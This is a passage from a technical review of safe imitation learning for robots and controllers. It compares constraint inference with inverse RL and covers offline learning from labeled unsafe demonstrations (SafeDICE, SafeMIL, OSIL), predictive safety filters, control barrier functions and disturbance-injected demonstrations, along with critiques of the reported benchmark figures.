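Constraint inference trains the constraint, the penalty weight for breaking it and the policy together. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the separate weight is unnecessary. A weight of 5 on a cost of 0.2 has the same effect as a weight of 1 on a cost of 1. If the learner may scale its inferred cost freely, it can include the weight in the cost and maximize reward minus cost, which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. They prove that this is equivalent to constraint inference when every positive multiple of an allowed cost function is also allowed. Malik and colleagues' φ does not meet this condition because it cannot exceed 1.

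Hugessen and colleagues tested the idea on the five MuJoCo tasks from the 2023 benchmark, with five seeds. Even their basic version generally had a lower violation rate than Malik and colleagues' method. An improved version, which collected more reward before the first violation, pushed the inferred cost toward zero in the expert's states, estimated future reward and future cost separately, and periodically reset part of the network. The difference was statistically significant on all four summary measures of reward and on three of the four measures of violations.

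They repeated the cheetah test with 20%, 50% and 80% unsafe demonstrations, where the 2023 benchmark had found constraint inference more robust than its GAIL-style baseline. Their improved version and Malik and colleagues' method both had violation rates near zero. Inverse reinforcement learning collected more reward on average, but the difference was clear only with 20% unsafe demonstrations.

Hugessen and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Their method used SAC and the older one used PPO, so the training algorithm may explain some of the difference, as it seems to on PointGoal1. They tried to rebuild the older method with SAC, but it performed poorly. Results also varied widely between seeds. They conclude that inverse reinforcement learning can compete with constraint inference, but not that it is always better.

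Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping the constraint separate from the reward. They prove that learning a correction to the reward requires fewer samples than learning a constraint, which favors the simpler approach, but the correction may no longer keep the policy safe in a new environment. Suppose a learner has inferred a penalty of 5 for crossing a hazard. That is enough to deter the policy if the shortcut through the hazard saves 3 points, but the policy will take the shortcut if it saves 8 in the next task. A constraint avoids this problem because training raises the penalty until crossing is no longer worthwhile.

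Hugessen and colleagues argue that their inferred cost can also serve as a constraint in a new task if training finds a new multiplier to weight it. Their method otherwise removes this multiplier, so it is needed only when the task changes. In their five robot tasks, they tested each policy under the conditions in which it trained, so the results do not show how well the inferred cost would transfer.

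## Fixed collections of good and bad demonstrations

Offline methods train only on stored runs, so training causes no violations. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDICE* that unsafe recordings often exist already, for example in the black boxes of crashed cars. Such an archive may contain a few runs known to be bad and many more that nobody has labeled. SafeDICE and two later methods, SafeMIL and OSIL, try to learn a safe policy from this mixture.

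### Training without labels, testing with them

Researchers recreate the situation with simulated data:

1. They start from stored runs for which the simulator recorded the reward and cost of every step.
2. They pick a few high-cost runs as the non-preferred demonstrations, and a much larger set of safe and unsafe runs as the union dataset.
3. They delete all rewards and costs. The learner sees only states, actions and which of the two sets a run belongs to.
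4. The learner trains on these runs without acting in the simulator.
5. The finished policy acts in the simulator, which records its true return and cost.

The non-preferred label applies to a whole run and doesn't identify which steps were unsafe. On PointGoal1, the non-preferred runs in one of these datasets have a mean cost of 88 over 1,000 steps, so about nine steps in ten are safe.

The plain baseline is behavior cloning on the whole union dataset, which copies safe and unsafe runs alike. Two other baselines use the non-preferred runs to weight each recorded step. *Discriminator-weighted cloning* trains a classifier to recognize non-preferred steps and gives less weight to steps that resemble them. *Preference-based cloning* learns a score that ranks union runs above non-preferred ones, and uses that score as the weight. Some union runs are as bad as the non-preferred ones, so part of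 this ranking is wrong.

### Where the stored runs come from

SafeMIL and OSIL were both tested on runs from DSRL, a collection by Liu, Guo and colleagues. It holds over 75,000 runs from 38 tasks, with 21 in Safety-Gymnasium, eight in the similar Bullet Safety Gym and nine in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The researchers produced the runs by training several constrained learners while gradually raising or lowering the cost budget. They then removed runs wherever many had nearly the same total cost and reward. The remaining runs cover a wide range of costs, but their proportions are artificial. A real driving archive would probably have far fewer serious violations for each ordinary trip.

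On DSRL, ordinary cloning of all runs exceeded the budget on 31 of the 38 tasks, while cloning only the safe runs exceeded it on seven. SafeMIL and OSIL use six of these tasks. Three require a walker, a swimmer or an ant to move fast without exceeding a speed limit, and the others are PointCircle2, PointGoal1 and PointButton1. Cloning only the safe runs met the budget on five of the six and exceeded it by only 7% on the swimmer task. On these six tasks, a method that could pick out the safe runs would therefore have solved most of the problem.

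PointGoal1 and PointButton1 are weak tests of this ability. Cloning all runs gave costs of 0.95 and 1.05 times the budget, so there was little unsafe behavior to remove.

### Subtracting the bad behavior

SafeDICE treats the union dataset as a blend of a good policy and a bad one. Let d(s, a) be the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting slightly less. If a fraction α of the union data comes from the bad policy, then

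d_union = (1 − α) d_good + α d_bad.

The non-preferred runs provide d_bad, so the good policy's share follows by subtraction. SafeDICE looks for the policy π that minimizes

D_KL( d_π ‖ (d_union − α d_bad) / (1 − α) ),

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another.

Suppose α is 40%, and the bad policy spends 10% of its time in a hazard that the good policy never enters. The hazard then makes up 4% of the union data, and subtracting 0.4 × 10% leaves nothing. In a place where both policies spend 10% of their time, the subtraction leaves 6%, and dividing by 0.6 gives the good policy's correct share of 10%.

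In practice α is unknown. A classifier estimates d_union / d_bad at each recorded step, and SafeDICE sets α to the smallest estimate. In the hazard this ratio is 4% / 10% = 0.4, which equals the true α because only the bad policy goes there. Jang and colleagues prove that if d_good / d_bad falls to ε or less somewhere, the recovered distribution is within ε/(1 + ε) of the true one in total variation distance. Their proof has a sign error, and the corrected bound is ε, which is only slightly larger when ε is small.

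The method then clones the union data, weighting each step based on the result of the subtraction. Discriminator-weighted cloning's results on a walking task varied widely with a setting that someone must tune. SafeDICE calculates α from the data, which is an advantage when trying a bad setting could cause an accident.

### Learning a cost from comparisons

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2025), in *SafeMIL*, instead learn a cost ĉ(s, a) between 0 and 1 for each step. They draw a bag of K pieces of non-preferred runs and a bag of K pieces of union runs, and give each bag B the score

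score(B) = (1/K) Σ_τ Σₜ γᵗ ĉ(sₜ, aₜ),

where τ runs over the pieces in the bag. Training adjusts ĉ to minimize

−log [ exp(score(bad)) / ( exp(score(bad)) + exp(score(union)) ) ],

which is small when the non-preferred bag has the higher score. The policy then clones the union runs, with each run weighted by exp(−C/β), where C is its learned total cost and β controls how sharply the weight falls.

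Comparing bags of runs instead of single runs makes the labels more reliable. A single union run may be as bad as a non-preferred one, but a large bag of union runs probably contains some good ones. If 10% of union runs are good, a bag of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one good run, and a bag of 64 has a 99.9% chance. The accompanying theorem assumes that all non-preferred runs have similar costs. If their costs differ, one good run might not lower the union bag's average cost below the non-preferred bag's.

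OSIL, a 2026 method by the same three researchers, also learns a cost by comparing non-preferred runs with union runs, but compares them in pairs. An additional training objective gives steps from the same short stretch of a run similar internal representations. Burnwal and colleagues then train the policy to minimize

−E[ log π(a|s) ] + λ E[ Q(s₀, π(s₀)) ].

The expression on the left is ordinary behavior cloning on the union data. Q is the total future cost that the learned cost function predicts if the policy acts from a starting state s₀, and λ is a penalty weight that rises when the predicted cost of the policy's actions is higher than that of the recorded ones. The method uses cloning in place of the missing reward because all union runs have high returns. The researchers prove that a policy close enough to the one that produced the union data cannot have a much lower return than that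 policy.

SafeMIL only decides which recorded runs to copy, whereas OSIL can also move the policy toward actions with a lower estimated cost than the recorded ones. This gives OSIL more room to improve, but makes it depend on an accurate Q-function. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that offline methods that estimate future cost were often either too risky or too cautious, which they attribute to errors in the estimates.

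### SafeDICE on its own data

DSRL was not yet available as a standard dataset when Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE, so they generated their own data. For each of five tasks, they trained one policy that took the cost into account and one that ignored it. The union dataset contained 2,000 to 5,000 runs from both policies, and the non-preferred set contained 10 to 80 runs from the unsafe one. They trained each method five times and tested each resulting policy on 500 runs. Costs in the table are raw, and CVaR covers the worst 10% of runs. The last column shows how much SafeDICE narrowed the cost gap between plain cloning and the good runs, as a share of that gap.

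| Task | Mean cost of good runs | Plain cloning: return; cost; CVaR | SafeDICE: return; cost; CVaR | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 72 | 100; 184; 393 | 100; 155; 404 | 26% |
| Walker | 56 | 98; 152; 531 | 100; 69; 125 | 87% |
| Quadruped | 97 | 100; 178; 328 | 100; 148; 309 | 37% |
| Goal | 14 | 94; 51; 110 | 92; 39; 93 | 32% |
| Button | 12 | 89; 98; 221 | 71; 71; 186 | 32% |

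SafeDICE had a lower mean cost than plain cloning and the other imitation baselines on every task. On the walker task, it removed most of the unsafe behavior, and the share of runs that violated the limit fell from 22% to zero. On the other four tasks, it closed only a quarter to just over a third of the gap. On the button task, the return also fell from 89 to 71. Jang and colleagues consider this drop desirable because the safe runs in the data had low returns.

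In cart-pole, the worst 10% of runs were no safer than with plain cloning. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the random starting positions, some of which make a violation unavoidable. That can only be part of the reason, because COptiDICE, an offline constrained learner that saw the true rewards and costs, had a CVaR of 184 on the same task.

### SafeMIL on six DSRL tasks

For SafeMIL, Burnwal and colleagues kept only DSRL runs with high returns. They treated the quarter with the least constraint violation as good and the quarter with the most as bad, and left out the rest. The union dataset contained 200 runs of both kinds, and the non-preferred set contained 50 bad runs. They trained each method with five seeds and tested each policy on 50 runs.

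Each cell gives return, cost and CVaR, all measured relative to COptiDICE. A return of 1 equals COptiDICE's return. Cost is the policy's mean cost minus COptiDICE's, so there may still be violations when the cost is 0. CVaR covers the worst 20% of runs and uses the same subtraction.

| Task | Plain cloning | Discriminator-weighted | Preference-based | SafeDICE | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
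| Walker | 0.97; 14.7; 61 | 0.97; 18.9; 67 | 0.96; 9.3; 34 | 0.97; 6.9; 29 | 0.99; 1.2; 7 |
| Swimmer | 0.87; 89.8; 222 | 0.82; 118.4; 269 | 0.80; 60.4; 181 | 0.88; 142.6; 321 | 0.87; 10.2; 56 |
| Ant | 1.00; 38.5; 128 | 1.01; 44.6; 127 | 0.99; 25.7; 99 | 1.01; 41.0; 120 | 0.95; 0.9; 5 |
| PointCircle2 | 1.08; 83.4; 227 | 1.08; 84.7; 228 | 0.88; 4.8; 28 | 1.04; 65.4; 195 | 0.94; 39.2; 107 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.70; 10.3; 49 | 1.64; 15.1; 59 | 1.59; 11.0; 54 | 1.75; 11.1; 51 | 1.46; 5.6; 41 |
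| PointButton1 | 1.02; −10.7; 85 | 1.14; −15.4; 70 | 0.90; −15.1; 65 | 1.08; −11.1; 95 | 0.95; −10.3; 97 |

SafeMIL had clearly lower costs than plain cloning on five of the six tasks and lost little return on the three speed-limit tasks. Preference-based cloning was much safer on PointCircle2. On PointButton1, COptiDICE had a higher mean cost than every other method, including plain cloning, but SafeMIL had the highest CVaR.

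Matching COptiDICE is not good evidence that a policy is safe. In the DSRL benchmark, COptiDICE exceeded the cost budget on five of these six tasks, reaching 8.61 times the budget on PointCircle2. Its costs may have differed in the study by Burnwal and colleagues, who trained it on different selections of runs. Neither the SafeMIL nor the OSIL study includes a policy cloned from only the good runs, which would show how much cost remains when the learner knows exactly which runs to copy.

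### Why SafeDICE did little better than cloning

The OSIL study uses the same six tasks, five seeds and 50 test runs per policy, but a different union dataset. This dataset includes every high-return run regardless of cost (673 runs on PointCircle2). The 50 non-preferred runs come from the costliest 30%. Plain cloning reproduced the data's high return and high cost. OSIL reduced the cost to about that of the Constrained Decision Transformer, which was given the true rewards and costs. SafeDICE performed much like plain cloning on most tasks.

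Burnwal and colleagues suggest that SafeDICE failed because it assumes that the union data contain only low-cost and high-cost runs, while their data also contain intermediate ones. The subtraction does leave the intermediate runs in place. Suppose 30% of the union runs have a cost of 10, 40% a cost of 60 and 30% a cost of 150, for an average of 72. Removing the highest-cost group lowers the average to about 39, which is well above 10 but little more than half of 72. Intermediate runs alone should therefore weaken SafeDICE, but not make it nearly useless.

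The SafeMIL results are stronger evidence against this explanation. SafeDICE requires union data without intermediate-cost runs, and the SafeMIL experiments met that requirement. SafeDICE still had almost the same cost as plain cloning on the ant, PointGoal1 and PointButton1 tasks. It did much worse than cloning on the swimmer task and better on the walker and PointCircle2 tasks. Something other than intermediate costs must explain much of its poor performance.

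Differences in the amount of data and the training settings are plausible causes. Jang and colleagues used at least 2,000 union runs, ten times as many as the SafeMIL study. Both later studies trained SafeDICE with a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.0003 and a gradient penalty of 10 instead of 0.1. The penalty discourages sharp changes in the classifier's output, so a high value may blur the boundary between good and bad behavior. Because the two later studies share these settings, they are not independent checks of SafeDICE.

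The rule for α is another possible cause, because α depends on the smallest ratio in the whole dataset. In the earlier example, if the classifier wrongly estimates a ratio of 0.01 at a single step, SafeDICE subtracts 1% of the bad behavior instead of 40%. The hazard's share of the data then stays at about 3.9% instead of falling to zero, and the result is nearly plain cloning. None of the three papers reports the estimated α on these tasks, so this is a conjecture. Running SafeDICE with its original settings on the DSRL data and reporting α would help separate the causes.

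The disagreement is also smaller than it first appears. Even on its own data, SafeDICE's results were closer to those of plain cloning than to those of the good runs on four of five tasks. The exception was its large success on the walker task, which was also one of the tasks where it did better than cloning in the SafeMIL study.

### What "3.7 times better" compares

Burnwal and colleagues report that SafeMIL's median performance is 3.7 times better than the best baseline. For each task, they divide the best baseline's normalized cost by SafeMIL's. The ratios are 29.88 for the ant, 5.97 for the swimmer, 5.54 for the walker, 1.86 for PointGoal1, 0.51 for PointButton1 and 0.12 for PointCircle2. The median is the average of the middle two ratios, 1.86 and 5.54, and no single task had a ratio near it. On PointButton1 and PointCircle2, SafeMIL had a higher cost than the best baseline.

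The ratios also use costs measured relative to COptiDICE's, which can greatly exaggerate a difference. On the ant task, the best baseline's cost was 25.7 above COptiDICE's, and SafeMIL's was 0.9 above. If COptiDICE had a cost of 20, the raw costs would be 45.7 and 20.9, a ratio of only 2.2. On PointButton1, both differences are negative, so their ratio has no clear meaning.

The 2.8 figure for OSIL again compares the method with the best baseline, using averages over all six tasks. On its cost scale, 0 is the cost of the Constrained Decision Transformer and 1 is the maximum cost per episode. A ratio on this scale has the same problem, because it compares distances from a reference learner, not numbers of violations. The 2.8 and 3.7 figures also use different reference learners, data and kinds of average, so comparing them does not show which method is safer.

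Percentage reductions also don't show whether a policy meets its cost budget. *PREFINE* (2026), which adjusts an existing policy using preferences between runs, reports over 60% fewer constraint violations and catastrophic failures while preserving the original reward behavior. A 60% reduction from a cost of 200, for example, would leave 80, which is still over a budget of 25.

### Fewer or less suitable bad runs

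Jang and colleagues reduced the number of non-preferred runs on the walker task from 50 to 5. They expected safety to worsen with fewer runs. As the number fell, SafeDICE's lead over the other methods grew. Preference-based cloning was about as good as SafeDICE with 50 runs but got worse with fewer. Discriminator-weighted cloning changed little, though it was less safe than SafeDICE throughout.

Burnwal and colleagues repeated this test for OSIL on PointCircle2 with 50, 20, 10 and 5 non-preferred runs. Performance fell gradually, but OSIL stayed ahead of the baselines at every size. They attribute the decline to the chance that a small set leaves out some kinds of violation. A robot learns nothing about moving obstacles, for instance, from five recordings of a robot entering marked hazards. Reducing the union dataset from 673 runs to 100 also made OSIL worse. Each of these tests covers a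 single task, so the number of non-preferred runs needed for other tasks could be quite different.

OSIL tolerated some wrong labels. It still outperformed the baselines on PointCircle2 when 20% of the runs labeled non-preferred were random union runs, but its performance fell as the share of wrong labels rose to 50%.

Low-return runs caused a more serious failure. When the researchers used bad runs with both high cost and low return, and added low-return runs to the union dataset, no method learned a safe policy on PointCircle2 or PointGoal1. A robot can earn a low return in many ways, such as standing still, circling or driving away from the goal, and a few examples cannot cover them all. The researchers avoided this problem in the main experiments by using the true rewards to remove low-return runs before deleting the labels. Anyone using a real archive without reward labels would need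 another way to remove these runs.

The learned cost was fairly accurate. It recovered the true total cost of union runs on the walker, ant and PointCircle2 tasks, and partly recovered it on the other three. Giving OSIL the true cost instead made almost no difference on the speed-limit tasks and improved the result on PointCircle2. On PointGoal1 and PointButton1, the learned cost produced safer policies with lower returns, which suggests it was too strict there.

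### Labeling the good runs instead

*DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) uses two labeled sets of demonstrations, one safe but possibly slow and the other high-performing but possibly unsafe, along with a larger unlabeled set that shows how the system moves. The method trains a policy to match the high-performing runs as closely as possible while allowing only state-action pairs that also occur in the safe runs. It ignores how often those pairs occur in the safe runs, so the policy need not copy the safe expert's slowness.

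Seo and colleagues prove that a policy that meets this condition exactly will, with high probability, never enter an unsafe region. In practice, a classifier has to estimate which pairs the safe runs cover, and its errors can let in unsafe pairs. The researchers tested the method on a new selection of DSRL runs and on a real mobile robot that learned to navigate from demonstrations by a human operating it remotely.

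Gaps in the data have opposite effects on these methods. DexDICE rules out a sharp but harmless turn if the safe runs never include one. SafeDICE, SafeMIL and OSIL, by contrast, have no label marking a particular dangerous turn as unsafe if it is missing from the non-preferred runs.

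## Racing, flying and arm control with known physical limits

The methods in the previous section had to infer which behavior was unsafe. For many machines, engineers can instead write the limit as a formula based on, for example, the distance from a car to the track edge, from a drone to an obstacle or from a joint to the end of its range. They often also have a model of how the machine moves. A controller that plans with this model can supply the demonstrations and label as many further states as DAgger needs.

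The usual expert is *model predictive control* (MPC). At every step it predicts a short way ahead, searches for the best sequence of actions within the limits, applies only the first action and starts again. Engineers copy such a controller mainly because the search is slow. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) reports that each decision for a robot arm took from 5.7 to 39 milliseconds, depending on how far ahead the controller planned. The expert may also need information that the finished machine won't have, such as the machine's exact position on a track when it has only a camera.

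### Three places to add safety

Researchers can add safety to the demonstrations, the training loss or the finished policy. When collecting demonstrations, they can make the expert stay within the limits, or push it toward danger so that it shows how to recover. In the loss, they can penalize actions that lead out of bounds, even if those actions are close to the expert's. A safety filter corrects the finished policy's actions while it runs, but it needs a model, and usually the exact state, on board the machine.

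*Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues, 2026) combines three safeguards in a simulation of one spacecraft approaching another. The approaching spacecraft must first stay outside a sphere around the target, then approach inside a cone. The expert controller stays within these limits, the training loss penalizes actions that break them, and a filter corrects any remaining errors. The filtered policy kept to the limits and performed about as well as the expert with far less computation.

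### What a safety filter checks

A filter has to check whether the machine will still be able to obey the limits later, because a machine that obeys them now may already be unable to avoid breaking them. For example, a car moving at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 meters to stop. If it is 6 meters from a wall and has no room to turn, it has broken no limit yet but will crash whatever the driver does.

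A *predictive safety filter* does this by planning an escape. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, built one for miniature remote-controlled cars and demonstrated it with human drivers and an imitation policy. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, … that solves

minimize ‖u₀ − u_proposed‖²,

subject to two conditions: the predicted path stays on the track, and it ends in a set of states from which a simple controller can follow the centerline indefinitely. The car then executes u₀. If the proposed action has a safe continuation, the filter leaves it essentially unchanged.

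The guarantee follows from the condition on the end of the path. If a safe plan exists now, then at the next step the car can follow the rest of it and add one step of the simple controller, which gives another safe plan. This holds if the model predicts the car's motion correctly and the car starts in a state with a safe plan.

A *control barrier function* replaces the search with a single condition. It is a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, and the filter accepts an action only if

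dh/dt ≥ −γ h(x).

If h is the distance to a wall and γ is 2 per second, a robot may approach at up to 2 m/s from one meter away but only 0.2 m/s from ten centimeters, so it never reaches the wall. This check is fast, but someone has to find a function for which the motors can always meet the condition. Meinert and colleagues use the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, which is v²/(2u) for a craft that approaches at speed v and can decelerate at u.

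### Racing with the filter only in training

Cao and Borrelli used a predictive filter to train a racing policy that then drives without it. Their simulated car races on an L-shaped track, and the policy receives the car's full state. The filter tries 57 actions around the proposed one. It picks the closest one after which braking and steering toward the centerline is predicted to keep the car on the track for 1.5 seconds, with 2 centimeters to spare.

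Training lasts 300 rounds, called epochs, and runs as follows:

1. Drive with a mixture of the expert and the policy, record the expert's action in each state reached, and add these pairs to the data. The expert's weight in the mixture starts at 1 and falls by 1% per epoch, to about 5% at the end.
2. Draw a small batch of data and take one gradient step that brings the policy's actions closer to the expert's.
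3. Take 16 states, half from the batch and half from a fixed collection. Compute the policy's action in each, and use the filter to find the nearest action that leaves an escape.
4. Take one gradient step that moves the policy's actions toward the corrected ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with the updated policy. The number of these safety steps per batch grows from one to eight over the course of training.
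6. Continue with the next batch, and return to step 1 at the end of the epoch.

Cao and Borrelli call this method interleaved because imitation and safety steps alternate. The penalty method they compare it with merges the two by minimizing the imitation error plus λ times the squared distance between the policy's action and the corrected one. In the interleaved method, λ instead scales the safety steps.

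In the tests, each trained policy drove without a filter for up to 12 laps from each of 120 starting positions, with three or six seeds per method. A violation means the car is more than 0.55 meters from the centerline or points more than 90° away from the track direction. Lap times include only laps completed before the first violation.

| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Violation rate | Mean lap time |
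|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 31 of 120 | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with filter | 0 of 120 | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Plain cloning | 55 of 360 | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Cloning of the filtered expert | 24 of 360 | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty, best weight (λ = 0.1) | 21 of 360 | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 149 of 720 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Penalty, λ = 10, as many filter calls as interleaved | 41 of 720 | 5.7% | 5.192 s |
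| Interleaved, λ = 10, one safety step | 84 of 720 | 11.7% | 5.142 s |
| Interleaved, λ = 10, corrections computed once per batch | 44 of 720 | 6.1% | 5.142 s |
| Interleaved, λ = 10, full method | 7 of 720 | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The full method had far fewer violations than plain cloning and lapped just as fast. Its six seeds had 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 and 2 violating episodes, whereas the penalty method at the same weight had between 8 and 73. Extra filter calls explain only part of this difference, because the penalty method with the same number of calls still violated the limits in 5.7% of episodes and was slower.

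The result holds only when the weight is large enough. At weights of 1 or less, the interleaved policies violated the limits in 137 of 1,080 episodes (12.7%), which is worse than the penalty method at its best. At weights of 10 and 100, they violated them in 13 of 1,080. A user could therefore choose a large weight without much tuning. With the penalty method, raising the weight from 0.1 to 10 made the policies both slower and less safe. The two methods also used different optimizers for their safety updates, which may explain some of the difference.

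None of this makes the training safe. Before epoch 90, nearly every test episode contained a violation regardless of the method, so training should be done in a simulator.

### Why safe labels are not enough

The clones of the filtered expert still broke the limits because cloning penalizes equal errors toward and away from the wall equally. If the expert steers at 0.30 to get around a corner, 0.28 and 0.32 have the same squared error, although one of them may put the car off the track. A racing expert drives near the edge, where small errors matter most. The safety steps correct only actions that would make a violation unavoidable, so they treat the two errors differently.

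MPC is also hard to imitate because it may pick different sides of an obstacle in nearly identical states when both sides have about the same cost. A policy trained with squared error then tends to steer between them, toward the obstacle. In *Statistically Consistent Approximate Model Predictive Control*, Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2025) replace squared error with a loss based on the expert's predicted future cost, which includes a penalty for violations. This loss is low for passing on either side and high for steering down the middle. They prove that a policy that minimizes this loss exactly converges to a safe controller as the data grow.

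Cao and Borrelli looked for the source of the interleaved method's advantage by training new policies on data from earlier training runs, using plain cloning with no safety steps. The new policies violated the limits in 13 of 360 episodes when the data came from an interleaved run and in 110 of 360 when it came from a plain cloning run. The first result is close to the 9 of 360 for policies from the interleaved variant that collected the data.

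Most of the improvement therefore came from the training data. The safety steps changed how the policy drove early in training, so the expert had to supply actions in different states. The expert's actions in those states were much safer to copy, even though the expert broke the limits in a quarter of its own episodes. The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because policies retrained on the plain run's data had twice as many violations as the original plain policies. Cao and Borrelli did not retrain on data from the penalty method, so it is unclear whether worse data also explain that method's higher violation rate.

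The paper's theory does not explain the racing result. It concerns a weakness of penalties that a single action can illustrate. Suppose the expert's action is 1.0 and the safe limit is 0.8. A penalty with weight λ settles at

(1 + 0.8λ) / (1 + λ),

which is 0.818 for λ = 10 and 0.802 for λ = 100, so it always ends slightly out of bounds. If training alternates imitation and safety steps instead, and takes more and more safety steps, the action approaches 0.8. Cao and Borrelli prove a version of this for whole networks, provided that each safety step moves the actions mostly toward the safe set.

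That condition fails in racing. The filter corrected only 6% to 7.5% of the states in the safety steps, and 88% to 95% of the resulting change, measured in squared units, fell on states that needed no correction. A network uses the same weights in every state, so correcting its action in one corner also changes its actions elsewhere. The theory fits much better on a simpler task in the same paper, where about 70% of the states needed correction. There, interleaved training led to violations in at most 1% of episodes, while the penalty method's rate ranged from 49% at a penalty weight of 10 to 1% at a weight of 1,000.

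### Racing from a camera with a learned safe set

The filter in this study needs a model of the car. Cao, Joa and Borrelli (2025), in *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing*, had earlier learned a substitute from data. One network predicts the car's next state, and another estimates the probability p that the car can still complete the lap from there. The policy π, which acts on its observation y, minimizes

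‖π(y) − u_expert‖² − λ log p(next state).

To train the second network, the researchers label every state on a successful run as safe. States on a failed run are harder to label, because the car may have been safe until shortly before the crash. The method counts them as unsafe unless they are close to states from successful runs.

The clearest result came from racing with a front camera and speed measurements. The policy completed 50 consecutive laps within about 80 epochs, whereas the baseline, behavior cloning with DAgger, never completed more than 10. But the policy's laps averaged 5.665 seconds, 18% longer than the expert's 4.805. The tests also favored a lucky policy, because every test began from the same starting state and the researchers stopped training once the policy had completed 50 laps for the second time. They recommend stopping at the peak because performance was unstable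 from epoch to epoch.

### Pushing the expert toward danger

If the training data decide so much, researchers can also change the data directly. In *SAFE-GIL* (Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues, 2024), the robot executes

π*(x) + d(x)

during data collection, where π*(x) is the expert's action and d(x) is a disturbance that pushes the robot toward an obstacle. The data record only π*(x). As the robot drifts toward the obstacle, the expert steers away, so the demonstrations include recoveries that an undisturbed expert would rarely need.

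To choose the disturbance, Ciftci and colleagues first calculate how close the robot would come to an obstacle if it steered as well as possible against the worst disturbance. They then pick the disturbance that reduces this distance fastest and vary its strength at random from step to step, up to a fixed bound. The calculation requires a model of the robot and the location of every obstacle, but only during data collection.

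Ciftci and colleagues tested SAFE-GIL on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, using demonstrations that a person flew around cylindrical obstacles. They tested each policy five times in each of four layouts, two of them new. The policy trained by plain behavior cloning collided in 11 of its 20 flights, and the SAFE-GIL policy in none. A policy that collides in one flight out of ten would still have a 12% chance of completing 20 flights without a collision, so the result shows a large improvement but does not establish that the risk is very low.

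The calculation becomes impractical beyond five or six state variables. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) therefore introduce MPC-SafeGIL, which estimates the worst disturbance by simulating hundreds of possible action sequences. On a small problem where they could compute both, the mean squared difference between the exact and estimated disturbances was 0.19, which they describe as low. Each disturbance was either +0.5 or −0.5, so the two pointed in opposite directions in about 19% of the states.

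Stronger disturbances made the policies safer in three simulated tasks. The disturbance bound is a fraction of the control range for the wheeled and four-legged robots, and a steering value in radians per second for the aircraft.

| Task | Disturbance bound | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot avoiding obstacles | 0.2; 0.4; 0.6 | 19%; 11%; 7% |
| Aircraft staying on a runway, by camera | 0.1; 0.3; 0.5 | 66%; 63%; 11% |
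| Four-legged robot avoiding obstacles | 0.3; 0.5; 0.7 | 37%; 34%; 19% |

Safer policies performed worse in the first two tasks. For the wheeled robot, the cost of collision-free runs rose by 6% from the weakest disturbance to the strongest. For the aircraft, the mean squared distance from the centerline rose from 9.5 to 14.1. If the disturbance is too strong, the robot reaches states from which even the expert cannot recover, and a real machine would then crash during data collection.

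The direction of the disturbance matters as well as its size. Adding random noise to the expert's actions did not make the clones safer on the wheeled and four-legged robots. It did help on a simulated racing car, though less than MPC-SafeGIL did. When Qiu and colleagues tested the racing policies on an unfamiliar track, the plain clone drove 26 meters on average, policies trained with random noise drove 43 or 49, and the MPC-SafeGIL policy drove 68.

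DAgger did worse than plain cloning on the original track. The expert there steers toward the nearest point on a planned route, which works near the route but produces abrupt, unreliable actions farther away. DAgger collects labels away from the route, so it works well only if the expert acts sensibly wherever the learner may end up.

GAIL had about as few collisions as MPC-SafeGIL on the four-legged robot with fewer than 60 demonstrations, but it reached the goal much less often. It tended to circle the obstacles or miss the goal.

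Qiu and colleagues also used MPC-SafeGIL to train a Crazyflie policy in simulation. It flew safely from 73 of 100 simulated starting positions, compared with 41 for the plain clone. On the real quadrotor, it completed 9 of 12 flights and the clone completed 3. They conclude that moving to hardware hurt the clone more than MPC-SafeGIL. But a policy with a 41% success rate would complete three or fewer of 12 flights about 20% of the time, so chance could explain the clone's drop. They also found that the clone often backed away from an obstacle and then kept flying backward, even when the way ahead was clear. Its training data contained few examples of backward flight, while MPC-SafeGIL's contained many.

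### A guarantee for the cloned controller

Disturbed demonstrations come with no proof of safety. Cosner, Yue and Ames (2022), in *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions*, ask when a clone inherits its expert's safety without a filter. Their expert meets the barrier condition with a margin to spare, and the proof shows that this margin can absorb the clone's errors. It requires that

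- the data include a state within a distance r₁ of every point on the boundary of the safe set,
- the clone's action differ from the expert's by at most M on those data,
- the clone's action change by at most L times the distance between two nearby states, and
- the expert's margins be large enough for the system and for r₁.

The machine then stays in a slightly larger set than the original. When γ = 1, the bound is

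h(x) ≥ −(L r₃ + M)² / (2φ),

where φ is one of the expert's margins and r₃ is slightly larger than r₁. If L r₃ + M = 0.2 and φ = 2, h can fall to −0.01, a little outside the intended limit. A designer can compensate by setting the limit a little further in.

This guarantee avoids the compounding errors of ordinary cloning because the clone does not need to follow the expert's path. Any path out of the safe set crosses the boundary, which the data cover densely. But dense coverage requires much more data as the number of state variables grows. The boundary for a pendulum with two state variables is a curve, but for a system with six it has five dimensions, and even ten samples along each would require 100,000 states.

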